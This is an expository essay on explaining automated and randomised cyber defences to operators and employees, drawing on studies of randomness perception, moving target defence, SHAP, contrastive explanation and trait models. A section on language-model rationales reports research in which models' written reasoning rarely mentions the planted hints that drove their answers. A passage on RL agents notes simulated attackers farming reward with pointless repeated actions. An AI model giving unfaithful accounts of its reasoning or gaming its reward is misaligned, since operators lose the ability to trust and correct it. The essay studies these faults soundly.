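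Not everyone regards these errors as a defect in people's reasoning. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) tests the idea that people's expectations reflect the short stretches of random events they see. A person tossing a fair coin waits about 30 tosses on average for four heads in a row, but only about 16 for two heads followed by two tails, so the streak is less likely to appear in a short session. If this view is right, operators might judge better from a year's record than from a week's. None of these experiments used a security log, so the size of the error among analysts is uncertain.

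### Defending against a random opponent

People can misread a random sequence and still respond to it reasonably well. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, had 927 American online participants defend against a computer-controlled attacker for 100 rounds. In each round, the defender chose whether to watch the network while the attacker chose whether to hack it, although participants saw only neutral labels for these choices. Defenders lost 2 points for watching when no attack came and 10 points for not watching when one did. Watching during an attack gained them 3 points on average, because they gained 10 points for each of the 65% of attacks it stopped and lost 10 for each one it missed.

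Each participant defended against one of three attackers. The random attacker hacked half the time, whatever the defender did. The minimax attacker used a mixed strategy, hacking with probability 2/15, which gives the defender the same average score for either choice. The adaptive attacker tracked the defender's past choices and picked the best reply to them. Participants also differed in what they knew about the result of watching during an attack. Some saw a fixed gain of 3 points, some knew the odds of winning or losing, and some knew only that they might win or lose. Everyone began with 200 points.

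| Attacker | Average final score | Best expected score | Rounds in which defenders watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 250 | 82% |
| Adaptive | 132 | 395.5 | 67% |
| Minimax | 67 | 67 | 47% |

The minimax score doesn't measure the defenders' skill, since every way of playing earns 67 on average. Yet the paper's abstract lists the minimax attacker among those people defended against best. The difference between scores against the random and adaptive attackers is more informative, and it depended on what the defenders knew. With fixed payoffs, they did about equally well against both, scoring 159 and 163. Defenders who did not know the odds averaged only 107 against the adaptive attacker, but uncertainty made no significant difference against the random one.

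People can learn to deal with a random source whose odds stay fixed, even though they cannot predict any single outcome. They did worse when the other side adapted and the results were noisy. By analogy, a defence that keeps learning may be harder to supervise than one that draws from fixed probabilities.

The analogy is limited. The defenders' best response to the random attacker was to watch in every round, so they never had to work out whether the attacker had changed. They also saw the result of every round, and the task took about five minutes. An operator works alongside the random system instead of against it, and has to justify its actions and notice its faults.

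Moisan and Gonzalez conclude instead that random defences, such as moving target defence, may be less effective than adaptive defences against human attackers. Their experiment only weakly supports this. The random attacker was easy to exploit because it ignored the payoffs and effectively tossed a coin, but the minimax attacker randomised in the right proportions, so defenders could not exploit it.

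### The comparison with weather forecasts

If people can respond sensibly to odds, operators may not need to understand individual decisions. When the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain on each of two successive days, people take an umbrella both days, and few demand to know why it rained on only one. Similarly, it may be enough for an operator to know that the defence isolates 80% of large transfers.

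This is right for planning, because an operator who expects ten large transfers next month can arrange for someone to deal with about eight isolated laptops. The odds are also much of the policy-level answer to the employee's question.

But people get frequent feedback on forecasts. Someone who checks the forecast every morning knows by evening whether it rained, and sees 365 outcomes a year. The operator may see one comparable transfer a week, and may never learn whether an allowed transfer was theft. Even with daily practice, people do not always understand forecasts. Bansal and colleagues cite research, including a study of weather forecasts, that found people have trouble interpreting statements of probability.

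Unlike people who read weather forecasts, operators also have to justify decisions to the people affected and find out whether the system is faulty. If the isolation rate falls from the advertised 80% to 60%, an operator who knows only the advertised rate will keep planning for eight isolations in ten until enough cases accumulate to show the drop.

### Supervising a network that keeps moving

With a moving target defence, operators also have to keep track of changes to the network itself. *Command and Control Requirements for Moving-Target Defense* (Carvalho, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) begins with two competing demands on the control system. It must give operators a clear picture of the network and any attacks, and it must act fast enough for the defence to work. In one earlier system the paper describes, the address that clients used to reach a service changed at random every few seconds.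 Operators could not approve each change, and a map of the addresses would be out of date almost as soon as they had read it.

Most moving target defences at the time left the analyst outside the automated loop, making up for the shortcomings of a process that was hard to see into. Carvalho and colleagues wanted analysts to take part in the loop, and their proposals amount to four requirements:

- Operators must be able to check that the defence is still working and keep it in line with what the organisation is doing.
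- The software should offer its own hypotheses about what is happening, with evidence that an analyst can accept or reject.
- The display should work in both directions. If it sorts traffic into normal, whitelisted and blacklisted, for example, an analyst could add a category for traffic that is both whitelisted and blacklisted, and the software would start looking for it.
- People must be able to set limits on what the software does, partly so that the defence does not deny service to the network it protects.

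The group's poster, *A Human-Agent Teamwork Approach to Moving Target Defense Command and Control*, lists among its aims observability, directability and interpredictability, which means that people and software can predict each other's actions. *A Coactive Approach to Moving Target Defense Command and Control* adds that the network must stay observable and predictable to ordinary users as well as administrators while it changes. This 2012 article argues for its requirements from general principles of teamwork and does not test them on operators. The researchers later built a prototype, which Carvalho, Eskridge and colleagues (2013) describe in *MTC2*.

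Observability is the easier aim to meet. A display that lists every machine's current and past addresses lets an operator follow a laptop from one day to the next, however often its address changes. The display does not explain why the defence picked a particular address, but the operator will rarely need to know.

Predictability is harder to achieve because an attacker must not be able to guess the next address. But operators can still predict what the defence will not do. Klein and colleagues argued in 2004 that setting explicit limits on an automated system makes its behaviour more predictable in the areas they cover. Limits also matter for safety. CSIAC's *Command and Control of Proactive Defense* warns that adding moving target defences raises the risk of "cyber friendly-fire", and describes a program that calculates the best set of defences for an administrator to deploy.

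Limits also make some faults easy to spot. If a defence may isolate at most five laptops an hour, a sixth isolation within an hour immediately shows a fault, without the operator having to collect 36 cases. A drop in the isolation rate from 80% to 60% would not break that limit, so an operator could detect it only by counting cases or reading the probabilities in the log.

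## What an explanation of a security decision can supply

Logs and limits help an operator spot some faults in a defence. The operator also needs explanations to justify the defence's decisions to other people and to decide when to override them. Developers can build several kinds of explanation, some of which fail when the defence acts at random.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

In *Explainable Security*, Viganò and Magazzeni (2018) proposed a research programme built on six questions about any explanation of a secure system: who, what, where, when, why and how. "Who" matters most for the laptop that a defence isolated on Tuesday and left alone on Wednesday, because the employee, the operator and an engineer looking for a fault each need a different explanation. Viganò and Magazzeni also count attackers among those who want explanations, since an attacker would like to know why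 an attempt failed.

Their "when" includes the moment of an attack. They imagine a supervisor at a nuclear power plant who has to judge whether an attack in progress will succeed. If the attacker keeps every manipulated reading within its normal tolerance, the supervisor may decide to do nothing. As for "where", they expect users to scroll past an explanation in a privacy policy and perhaps never find one on a separate web page. They prefer to attach the explanation to the system itself, possibly with a digital signature, though they admit that protecting it from attackers would take a lot of work. The paper sets an agenda and reports no tests with users.

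Pieters (2010), in *Explanation and Trust*, separates two attitudes that an explanation can aim for, borrowing the distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Confidence means relying on something without weighing the risks or the alternatives, as most people rely on the electricity supply. Trust means deciding to rely on something after weighing the risks and alternatives, as a careful saver chooses a bank. Either would count as operator trust in the wider sense, but neither is related to the machine trust that a defence computes about a laptop.

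An explanation meant to create confidence justifies the decision without showing how the system works, while one meant to create trust reveals some of the workings and some of the risks. Pieters's main example is electronic voting. Dutch voters had to use the method their local authority chose, so the government only needed them to feel confident, and told them the machines were fast and accurate. This worked until a pressure group attacked the machines' security and people began to compare them with paper voting. The Netherlands then gave up electronic voting. In British trials, voters could choose between several methods, so details about those methods were useful to them.

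By this reasoning, the employee should get an explanation for confidence because they have no say in which defence the company runs, and the operator should get one for trust because they can override the defence. But an explanation for confidence can succeed even when the decision was wrong. "An independent laboratory has certified this software" would reassure the employee equally well whether the isolation was sensible or foolish.

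More detail does not always improve an explanation. Pieters argues that a complete record of the system's reasoning can reduce the confidence of someone who wanted only a brief reason, and that an explanation for trust also fails when it has more detail than the user can take in. He bases these conclusions on conceptual analysis, not user tests.

### Five kinds of explanation

The differences between kinds of explanation are easiest to see in a defence with no randomness. Suppose, as before, that the defence keeps a risk value for each laptop and isolates the laptop when that value reaches 0.7. On Tuesday an odd log-in had raised one laptop's risk to 0.5, and the transfer raised it to 0.75. By Wednesday the risk had faded to about 0.05, and an identical transfer raised it to only 0.52.

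Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players:

1. Start from the score the system would give without knowing any of the inputs. This is usually an average over many cases, but here it is 0.
2. Add the inputs one at a time, and note how much each one changes the score.
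3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs, and average each input's changes.

On Tuesday the log-in adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after the transfer, so its share is the average, 0.375. The transfer's share is also 0.375, and the two shares add up to the 0.75. On Wednesday the leftover risk gets about 0.04 and the transfer about 0.49. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders, so practical software uses shortcuts.

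The transfer gets a larger share on the day the defence allowed it. The arithmetic is correct, but an employee who saw only Wednesday's shares would find them confusing. An operator who compares the two days can see that the contribution from earlier events fell from 0.375 to 0.04, which explains why the outcomes differed.

Attributions can also identify the wrong component. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) examines detectors for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as water treatment plants. Operators need to know which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated. The detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or long after an attack began, and attributions computed at those moments were inaccurate. Combining several attribution methods helped. The paper suggests that attributions may be useful for work that isn't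 done in real time, so they might suit a review on Thursday better than a decision during Wednesday's transfer.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Viganò and Magazzeni describe a database that shows the user why it refused a request and which extra permissions would have let the request through. In the laptop example, the defence isolates the laptop after the transfer only if the stored risk is already at least 0.4. A risk of 0.5 takes just under two hours to fade to that level, so the defence would have allowed Tuesday's transfer if the employee had started it two hours after the log-in. The employee or a thief could use this explanation to time a transfer so that the defence allows it.

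A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action and not that one?" People seem to ask this kind of question naturally. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* reports a user study in which most questions about automated plans took this form. The answer depends on which alternative the person has in mind. The employee is comparing Tuesday with Wednesday and needs to hear only that an odd log-in came shortly before the first transfer but not the second. The operator may be comparing isolation with a milder action, such as slowing the connection down.

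An evidence trace lists what the defence observed and the steps it took. Tuesday's trace would show the log-in, the risk of 0.5, the transfer, the new risk of 0.75, the threshold and the isolation. This kind of explanation is the most useful for an engineer, who can check each step, but readers have to find the important line themselves.

A policy-level explanation describes the general rule and its purpose. Here, the defence isolates a laptop when two suspicious signals occur close together, because one alone is usually harmless. Of the five explanations, only this one would help the operator predict what happens on Thursday.

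### When the defence draws its action at random

Now suppose the defence keeps no risk values. After each large transfer, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and isolates the laptop if the number is below 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. On Tuesday it drew 0.31 and isolated the laptop, and on Wednesday it drew 0.87 and did not.

| Explanation | What it supplies for each day | Does it account for the difference? |
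|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The transfer's size raised the probability of isolation to 0.8 | No, because the shares are the same on both days |
| Counterfactual | The defence would not have isolated the laptop after a small transfer | Only by changing the random number |
| Contrastive, between days | Nothing about the laptop or the transfer | No |
| Evidence trace | The probability and the number drawn | Yes, but with no reason that the employee could dispute |
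| Policy-level | The defence isolates four in five such laptops, to deter thieves at less cost to staff | It accounts for why the days can differ, but not for which day went which way |

If the software explains the defence's actions instead of the probabilities behind them, attribution can produce false reasons, which is worse than producing none. Many tools treat a system as a black box and look for patterns in its past decisions. Suppose the record holds ten large transfers, two from each weekday, and the defence allowed two of them at random. There is a one in nine chance that both fell on the same weekday. The tool could also try the hour, the department and the destination. With enough such features, one will probably match by chance, and the tool would then give the operator a clear and specific but false reason for the decisions.

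Contrasting one action with another can mislead in a different way. In the earlier two-server example, inspecting either server gives the same average loss of 0.8 a day against an attacker who plays as well as possible. It would therefore be false to say that the defence inspected the first server because that would lose less. A true explanation has to compare policies. Always inspecting the first server loses 1 a day once the attacker notices, while the random policy loses 0.8.

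### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built explanations that compare whole policies, as part of a project on how people and automated defences can respond to attacks together. They tested the explanations on people, but with a delivery robot in place of a cyber defence.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, consider a robot that has to cross a building quickly, without hitting things or disturbing people in their offices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty.) The robot chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

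C = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ express how much each goal matters. To explain its plan, the software searches, for each goal, for another plan that does clearly better on that goal while giving up as little as possible on the others. It then fills in a template that states what the other plan would improve, what it would make worse, and that the robot rejected it because the improvement did not justify the losses. In an example from *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), the robot chooses a route that takes five minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions. Another route would take four minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and far more disturbance to people in private offices.

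A cyber defence could use the same template to report that slowing the laptop's connection would have saved the employee half a day's work but let a thief take another gigabyte. But the method compares only plans that always take the same action in the same situation. Sukkerd and colleagues deliberately excluded randomised plans, partly because they are harder to describe. Someone would have to extend the method before it could explain why a company should inspect one server on four days in five, chosen at random.

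The experiment tested whether people could tell when the robot's priorities differed from their own. The researchers recruited 106 online workers and discarded the answers of seven who failed checks on their understanding. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel, and decided whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities. The 49 people in the control group saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 in the other group also saw an explanation that compared the plan with one to three alternatives. Everyone answered three questions that counted towards the results.

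The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The paper describes this as making people 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. Its statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Robot's plan was the best | A better plan existed |
|---|---|---|
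| Without explanation | 68% | 44% |
| With explanation | 89% | 75% |

Participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot, as Garlan notes, so when it was wrong they judged correctly only 44% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. This is the most worrying result for anyone who supervises an automated system. Participants were no less confident in those cases, so their confidence didn't help them notice their mistakes. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and helped people catch a bad plan about as much as they helped them recognise a good one.

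It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. Participants who saw the alternatives could work out their cost from the price list and compare it with the cost of the robot's plan, ignoring the robot's reasons. A list of alternatives without reasons might have worked just as well, but no group in the experiment received one. The participants were also told exactly what they were supposed to want, whereas an operator rarely has prices for both an hour of an employee's time and a gigabyte of customer data.

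Later work lets people choose the alternative. In the approach Garlan describes, the user asks "why not go that way?", and the planner adds the request as a constraint, makes a new plan and reports what the change would make worse. According to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a project bulletin, the team has also built xGames, a security tool that lets an operator explore a model of the contest between attacker and defender and ask "why", "why not" and "what if". *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposes something similar for policies that software has learned by trial and error. The software simulates the learned policy and the one the user has in mind, then reports how the results differ. For a random defence, it would have to simulate each policy many times and compare the averages.

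No operator could read such a comparison for every decision. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) proposes explaining only "critical states", where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. A defence that followed this rule would explain why it isolated a laptop but not why it let through each ordinary email.

### When an explanation is worth the delay

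An attack continues while the operator reads an explanation, so the Carnegie Mellon team treats explaining as an optional action for the defence. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, which include the delay and the chance that the operator will make a bad decision. Software then calculates whether explaining would improve the expected result. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the approach with a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic. Whether to explain in that example depends on how capable the operator is and on the drawbacks of producing the explanation, according to *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop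 Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020). *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the framework on a realistic industrial control system.

A small calculation shows how such a model works. Suppose the laptop has just begun to send its 2 GB, which will take 160 seconds. If this is theft, the company loses £10 for every second of the transfer, or £1,600 in all. If it is harmless, isolating the laptop wastes £500 of work. The defence wants to isolate it and can ask the operator first:

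- Without an explanation, the operator answers in 10 seconds, stopping 50% of mistaken isolations but also 20% of correct ones.
- With an explanation, the operator answers in 40 seconds, stopping 80% of mistaken isolations and only 10% of correct ones.

If the chance of theft is 20%, the expected loss with an explanation is

0.8 × (0.2 × £500) + 0.2 × (0.1 × £1,600 + 0.9 × £400) = £80 + £104 = £184.

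The £400 is what a thief takes during the 40 seconds of reading. The same method gives the other expected losses:

| What the defence does | 20% chance of theft | 60% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates at once, without asking | £400 | £200 |
| Asks, without an explanation | £280 | £340 |
| Asks, with an explanation | £184 | £352 |
| Isolates at once, then explains and asks | £112 | £136 |

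If the defence has to choose between the first three options, it should give the operator an explanation when theft is unlikely and act without consulting the operator when theft is likely. When the probability of theft is 60%, an explanation still improves the operator's judgement, but the harm from the delay outweighs that benefit.

The last option is the best in both columns because the thief gains nothing while the operator reads. This comparison assumes that cutting a laptop off for 40 seconds does no harm. That is roughly true for most office laptops, but industrial equipment such as a water treatment pump may not tolerate even a brief interruption. The figures also leave out the demand on the operator's attention. An operator with thirty alerts waiting would need 20 minutes to read all the explanations.

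The result depends heavily on how the explanation affects the operator, which is what a designer is least likely to know. An explanation that persuades the operator instead of informing them might lead them to stop only 30% of mistaken isolations. At a 20% chance of theft, the expected loss from asking with an explanation would then rise from £184 to £384, and the company would do better to ask without one. A model of this kind can compare explanations only after somebody has measured their effects on real operators.

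### Explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning

Software could turn the robot's goals and weights into sentences because its designers had written them down. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such record of why it selects one action over another, so researchers have tried to find out by examining its inputs, its training and the steps it may take.

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of agents' inputs. The researchers trained agents to defend a simulated factory network. Each agent saw four bits of information about every computer, showing whether an attacker had scanned it or broken in and what level of access the attacker had gained. To find out whether the agents were defending the network or had found some trick for scoring well, the researchers computed SHAP values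 and ran an ablation study, removing one type of information at a time and measuring how much worse the agent did.

Both methods identified the attacker's level of access as the most important information. Without it, one agent's average score fell from about −18 to about −781, where 0 is the best possible score. This is good evidence that the agents responded to intrusions, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that they "are aware" that they need to remove attackers. A simple rule that reacted to the same information would produce the same pattern.

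SHAP ranked the success of the agent's previous action as the least important information, yet removing it made the average scores of two agents two to three times worse. An operator who saw a low attribution for an input might wrongly conclude that the defence could work without it.

*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) examines how an agent's policy develops during training, which methods such as SHAP do not show because they explain one decision at a time after training has finished. It tracks the agent's internal estimates as it learns, including how much future reward the agent expects from each action and how wrong those expectations turn out to be. The agents are simulated attackers, which companies can use to test their defences. Some of them can accumulate reward by repeating pointless actions, such as connecting again and again to the same service, and a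 graph of the total reward would not reveal this. Tracking the estimates also showed that a common technique for speeding up training, which replays the most surprising experiences more often, could make learning worse in large networks.

Applied to a defender, this approach could help show whether a learned probability is left over from training that stopped too early. That is less likely if the record shows that the probability settled long before training ended, though the agent could still have settled on a bad policy. Goel and colleagues expect their method to extend to defenders, but they evaluated it on attackers in simulation and have not yet tried it with practitioners.

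Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the explanation into how the defence makes decisions. Their software first estimates from past records which events cause others. It turns these estimates into a map of permitted steps, so that the defence normally has to gather evidence between a first alert and a drastic response. Two learned policies then assess each case, one looking for threats and the other favouring caution. The operator sees the evidence, the competing interpretations and how far the two assessments differ. The system also computes a score from the quality of the explanation, the amount of evidence and the agreement between the policies, and a person decides when the score is low.

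For the laptop, one policy might produce arguments for theft and the other for an unscheduled backup. An operator could use that disagreement even if the final choice were random, because it shows what information would settle the matter. The map of permitted steps also makes some faults obvious, such as isolating a laptop before collecting the required evidence. The map is not a complete safeguard, because it is based on estimated causes and because, where a step is uncertain, the software alerts a person instead of forbidding it.

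Zhang and colleagues tested the design on a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Its false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems. This measures how well the system detects attacks, not whether its explanations help anyone. The researchers also report that the score rises with the amount of evidence and with agreement between the policies, but this is expected because the score is partly calculated from those two things. A better test would be whether operators who see the score make fewer mistakes.

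### Reasons written by a language model

SHAP measures how the inputs affect a score, and a trace records steps that the software carried out. A language model generates its written explanation in the same way as its verdict, and the explanation has no such built-in connection with whatever caused the verdict. It may still seem the best source of explanations because it is fluent, specific and well organised.

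Researchers have tested whether a model's explanation reveals what caused its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These were multiple-choice questions rather than security alerts, and both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current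 products. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may be less reasoning to check.

A model's rationale cannot include some causes of its verdict. For example, other customers' requests can change the order of the server's arithmetic, which can change the verdict, but the model has no information about this. In Suzuki's tests, the stated grounds sometimes changed between runs while the verdict stayed the same. When this happens, an operator has reason to doubt that any one set of grounds was decisive.

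An engineer can test whether a model's stated reason affected its decision. Suppose the model closes an alert and writes that the outside address belongs to the company's backup provider. The engineer can replace the address with an unknown one, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Because the output varies, each version needs several runs, but the engineer can finish dozens in an afternoon. If the model closes the alert just as often with the unknown address, the stated reason probably made little difference, although the model may have had other reasons that were sufficient by themselves.

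A trace of the agent's searches may reveal more than its written explanation does. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, one type of agent dismissed nearly all real attacks when its searches returned nothing. Such an agent might close the laptop's alert with a paragraph about normal business activity, but the list of searches would immediately show that they had found nothing.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because a good reason for a decision need not be its cause. Pieters compares this with science, where the way a researcher arrives at an idea is separate from the evidence that later supports it. If the operator looks up the address and finds that it belongs to the backup provider, the company has a sound reason for allowing the transfer, whatever led the model to its verdict. That may be all the employee needs, but an engineer who wants to know whether the model will make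 the same decision next week needs the actual cause.

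## Describing a defence by human-like traits

A description of a defence's character might be enough for an operator who wants to know what it will probably do next week but does not need the cause of any single decision. People often describe each other this way. Telling colleagues that the new finance manager is cautious is useful, even though it doesn't explain any decision the manager has made. A designer could similarly describe a defence as, for example, wary of large transfers.

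### What a trait model contains

A trait model is a compact statement of a system's tendencies in terms used for people, such as wary, trusting or comfortable. An adjective alone predicts very little, so a useful entry for the laptop defence would need more detail:

> The defence is wary for a day after any sign of an attack on the company, so it is wary about half the time. It isolates 90% of laptops that make large transfers while wary, and 30% otherwise.

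This entry includes a situation, a rate for it, and when the rate changes. Without that last detail, the entry could not help to explain why the defence isolated a laptop on Tuesday and allowed the same transfer on Wednesday, because a fixed trait would be the same on both days. Psychologists would call this kind of wariness a state, since it comes and goes, and keep "trait" for a lasting tendency, but a trait model can include both.

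A system can have a trait model without a human-like voice or face, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. A line of plain text is enough to state a trait model. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of how people's trust changes when an artificial agent looks or sounds almost human. It cites an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended on how good the advice was.

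Some research models the operator, including their personality, rather than the defence. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used features of the user, including extraversion and neuroticism, to predict how that person's trust in an automated threat detector would change. A framework from the Carnegie Mellon project led by Garlan and Schmerl uses the operator's personality to decide how much explanation to give. Its developers illustrated it with a game played by a virtual human.

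Developers can also instruct a language model to behave like an extravert or a cautious person. This is meant to change the software's behaviour, whereas a trait model describes its existing behaviour. Describing a defence as "wary of this laptop" may only mean that it has computed a low trust value for the laptop. *Foreground Trust as a Security Paradigm* presents a similar approach, Device Comfort, which builds reasoning about trust and comfort into mobile devices.

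### The intentional stance

The best-known justification for describing machines in mental terms comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and compares three ways to predict its next move:

- From the physical stance, the player works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice.
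- From the design stance, the player uses knowledge of the program and assumes that every part works as intended.
- From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and works out the most rational move.

Dennett argued that even the designers of the best chess computers could no longer predict them from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. The prediction does not depend on whether the computer really has beliefs. He called this approach "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it borrows only the ideas of rationality, perception and action from human life.

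This argument supports trait models less than it seems to. Dennett's innocent version leaves out peculiarly human attitudes and foibles, and wariness is arguably one of those. He also says that when a person's behaviour makes no sense as the rational pursuit of goals, an observer who has watched them for long enough can predict it from their usual patterns of response. He counts this as a kind of design stance. A trait model that lists isolation rates is closer to this than to the chess player's reasoning.

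A trait model may have an advantage when a defence randomises. Dennett warns that the intentional stance predicts poorly when a system's goals and information do not single out one best move. In the two-server game, for example, an operator who reasons from the defence's goals can work out that it should inspect the first server on four days in five, but not what it will do today. A trait model also gives only a rate, but the operator does not have to calculate it, and the model still works if the defence's policy is not the rational one.

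The intentional stance is least helpful when something breaks. Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. He also observed that when someone acts unexpectedly, people first suppose that the person has different information or priorities, and only later question their rationality. If a fault causes a defence described as "wary" to isolate the payment server, an operator with the same habit might assume that it detected a threat and leave it running.

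In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a more practical standard. He argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. He pointed out that even someone with a complete listing of a program usually cannot observe its state at a given moment, and may find it easiest to express what they do know by ascribing a belief or a goal to the program. An engineer can sometimes diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough of the code to find where that belief came from.

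McCarthy added that the description must distinguish the machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. "Wary" does this if the defence is sometimes not wary, or if other defences are less wary. If a vendor calls every product vigilant at all times, the word gives the operator no information.

### Do people predict each other by traits?

The argument for trait models depends on four assumptions. People already predict each other by traits, so operators would need little training. A trait can summarise a distribution of actions, which an explanation of a single decision cannot do. Designers can tie the word for a trait to a real variable in the software. Operators will understand that word as the designers meant it.

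The review *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar argument from 2011, that software which monitors its own reasoning should describe itself in the terms of everyday psychology. According to this argument, people will think of the software in human terms anyway, so a matching description should make it more predictable and easier to control.

People describe even very simple things in human terms. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Viewers credited the shapes with intentions, emotions and personality traits. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) collected more than 1,300 explanations of 14 driving scenarios. Participants rated explanations that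 mentioned a purpose as better than counterfactual ones, whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings measure what people like in an explanation, which may differ from what helps them predict what the car will do.

The evidence that people rely on traits in particular is mixed. Korman and Malle (2016), in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, note that social psychologists have generally regarded traits as people's main tool for understanding behaviour, while researchers in other fields think that people mostly cite mental states such as beliefs and desires. When Korman and Malle asked people to explain puzzling behaviour, for which a trait might seem an easy explanation, people still cited mental states. The same seems true of robots. When participants in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) expected a human-like explanation from a robot,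 they mostly expected it to describe what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very rarely what it felt. This suggests that "it detected an odd log-in" would sound more natural to an operator than "it was feeling wary".

Knobe and Malle use the example of Jessie, who punishes her son, to show how the two kinds of explanation differ. She might have punished him because he broke the window, or because she is a tyrant. The broken window is her reason. Her tyranny helps to explain why that reason was enough, but it isn't itself a reason, because she would never think "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son". Similarly, the size of the transfer is the nearest thing the defence has to a reason for isolating the laptop, and its wariness explains why that size was enough on Tuesday. An employee disputing the isolation needs the reason, while the trait is more useful to an operator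 planning for next week.

### How well a trait predicts single actions

People's traits are often poor predictors of what they will do on one occasion. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes how a critique of traits' predictive power started the person–situation debate, a long dispute in psychology over whether lasting dispositions or circumstances matter more. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis that compared people's scores on self-control questionnaires with their performance on tests of mental control. The average correlation was only 0.10. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average on the questionnaire has about a 53% chance of scoring above average on the test. The correlation is low partly because the tests are unreliable.

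One response, called Whole Trait Theory, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A sociable person is sometimes quiet, but less often than other people. This view suits a randomising defence, because its software contains the probabilities that make up the distribution. Designers can also make a defence's actions follow its traits far more closely than a person's do.

The defence in the sample entry shows what such a label could add. It is wary half the time. It isolates 90% of laptops when wary and 30% otherwise, which makes 60% overall. An operator who cannot see the label does best by always predicting isolation.

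| What the operator sees | Isolation rate | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | Isolate | 60% |
| "Wary" | 90% | Isolate | 90% |
| "Not wary" | 30% | Allow | 70% |

Each label appears half the time, so an operator who uses the label is right (90% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 80% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points.

The label may sometimes be wrong, perhaps because the screen updates only once an hour or because someone wrote the entry before the company retrained the defence. An operator who follows a wrong label predicts isolation when the true rate is 30%, or predicts that the defence will allow the transfer when it does so only 10% of the time. That operator is right in 20% of such cases. If the label is wrong in a fraction e of cases, whichever state the defence is in, the operator's overall accuracy is

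0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e = 0.8 − 0.6e.

When the label is wrong a third of the time, accuracy falls to 60%, the same as without the label. If it is wrong more often than that, the operator would do better to ignore it.

The correlation between the label and the defence's actions is 0.61 when the label is accurate and 0.20 when it is wrong a third of the time. For a rough comparison with human traits, the self-control questionnaires had a correlation of 0.10 with test scores. A label that predicted the defence's actions only that well would not improve the operator's guesses.

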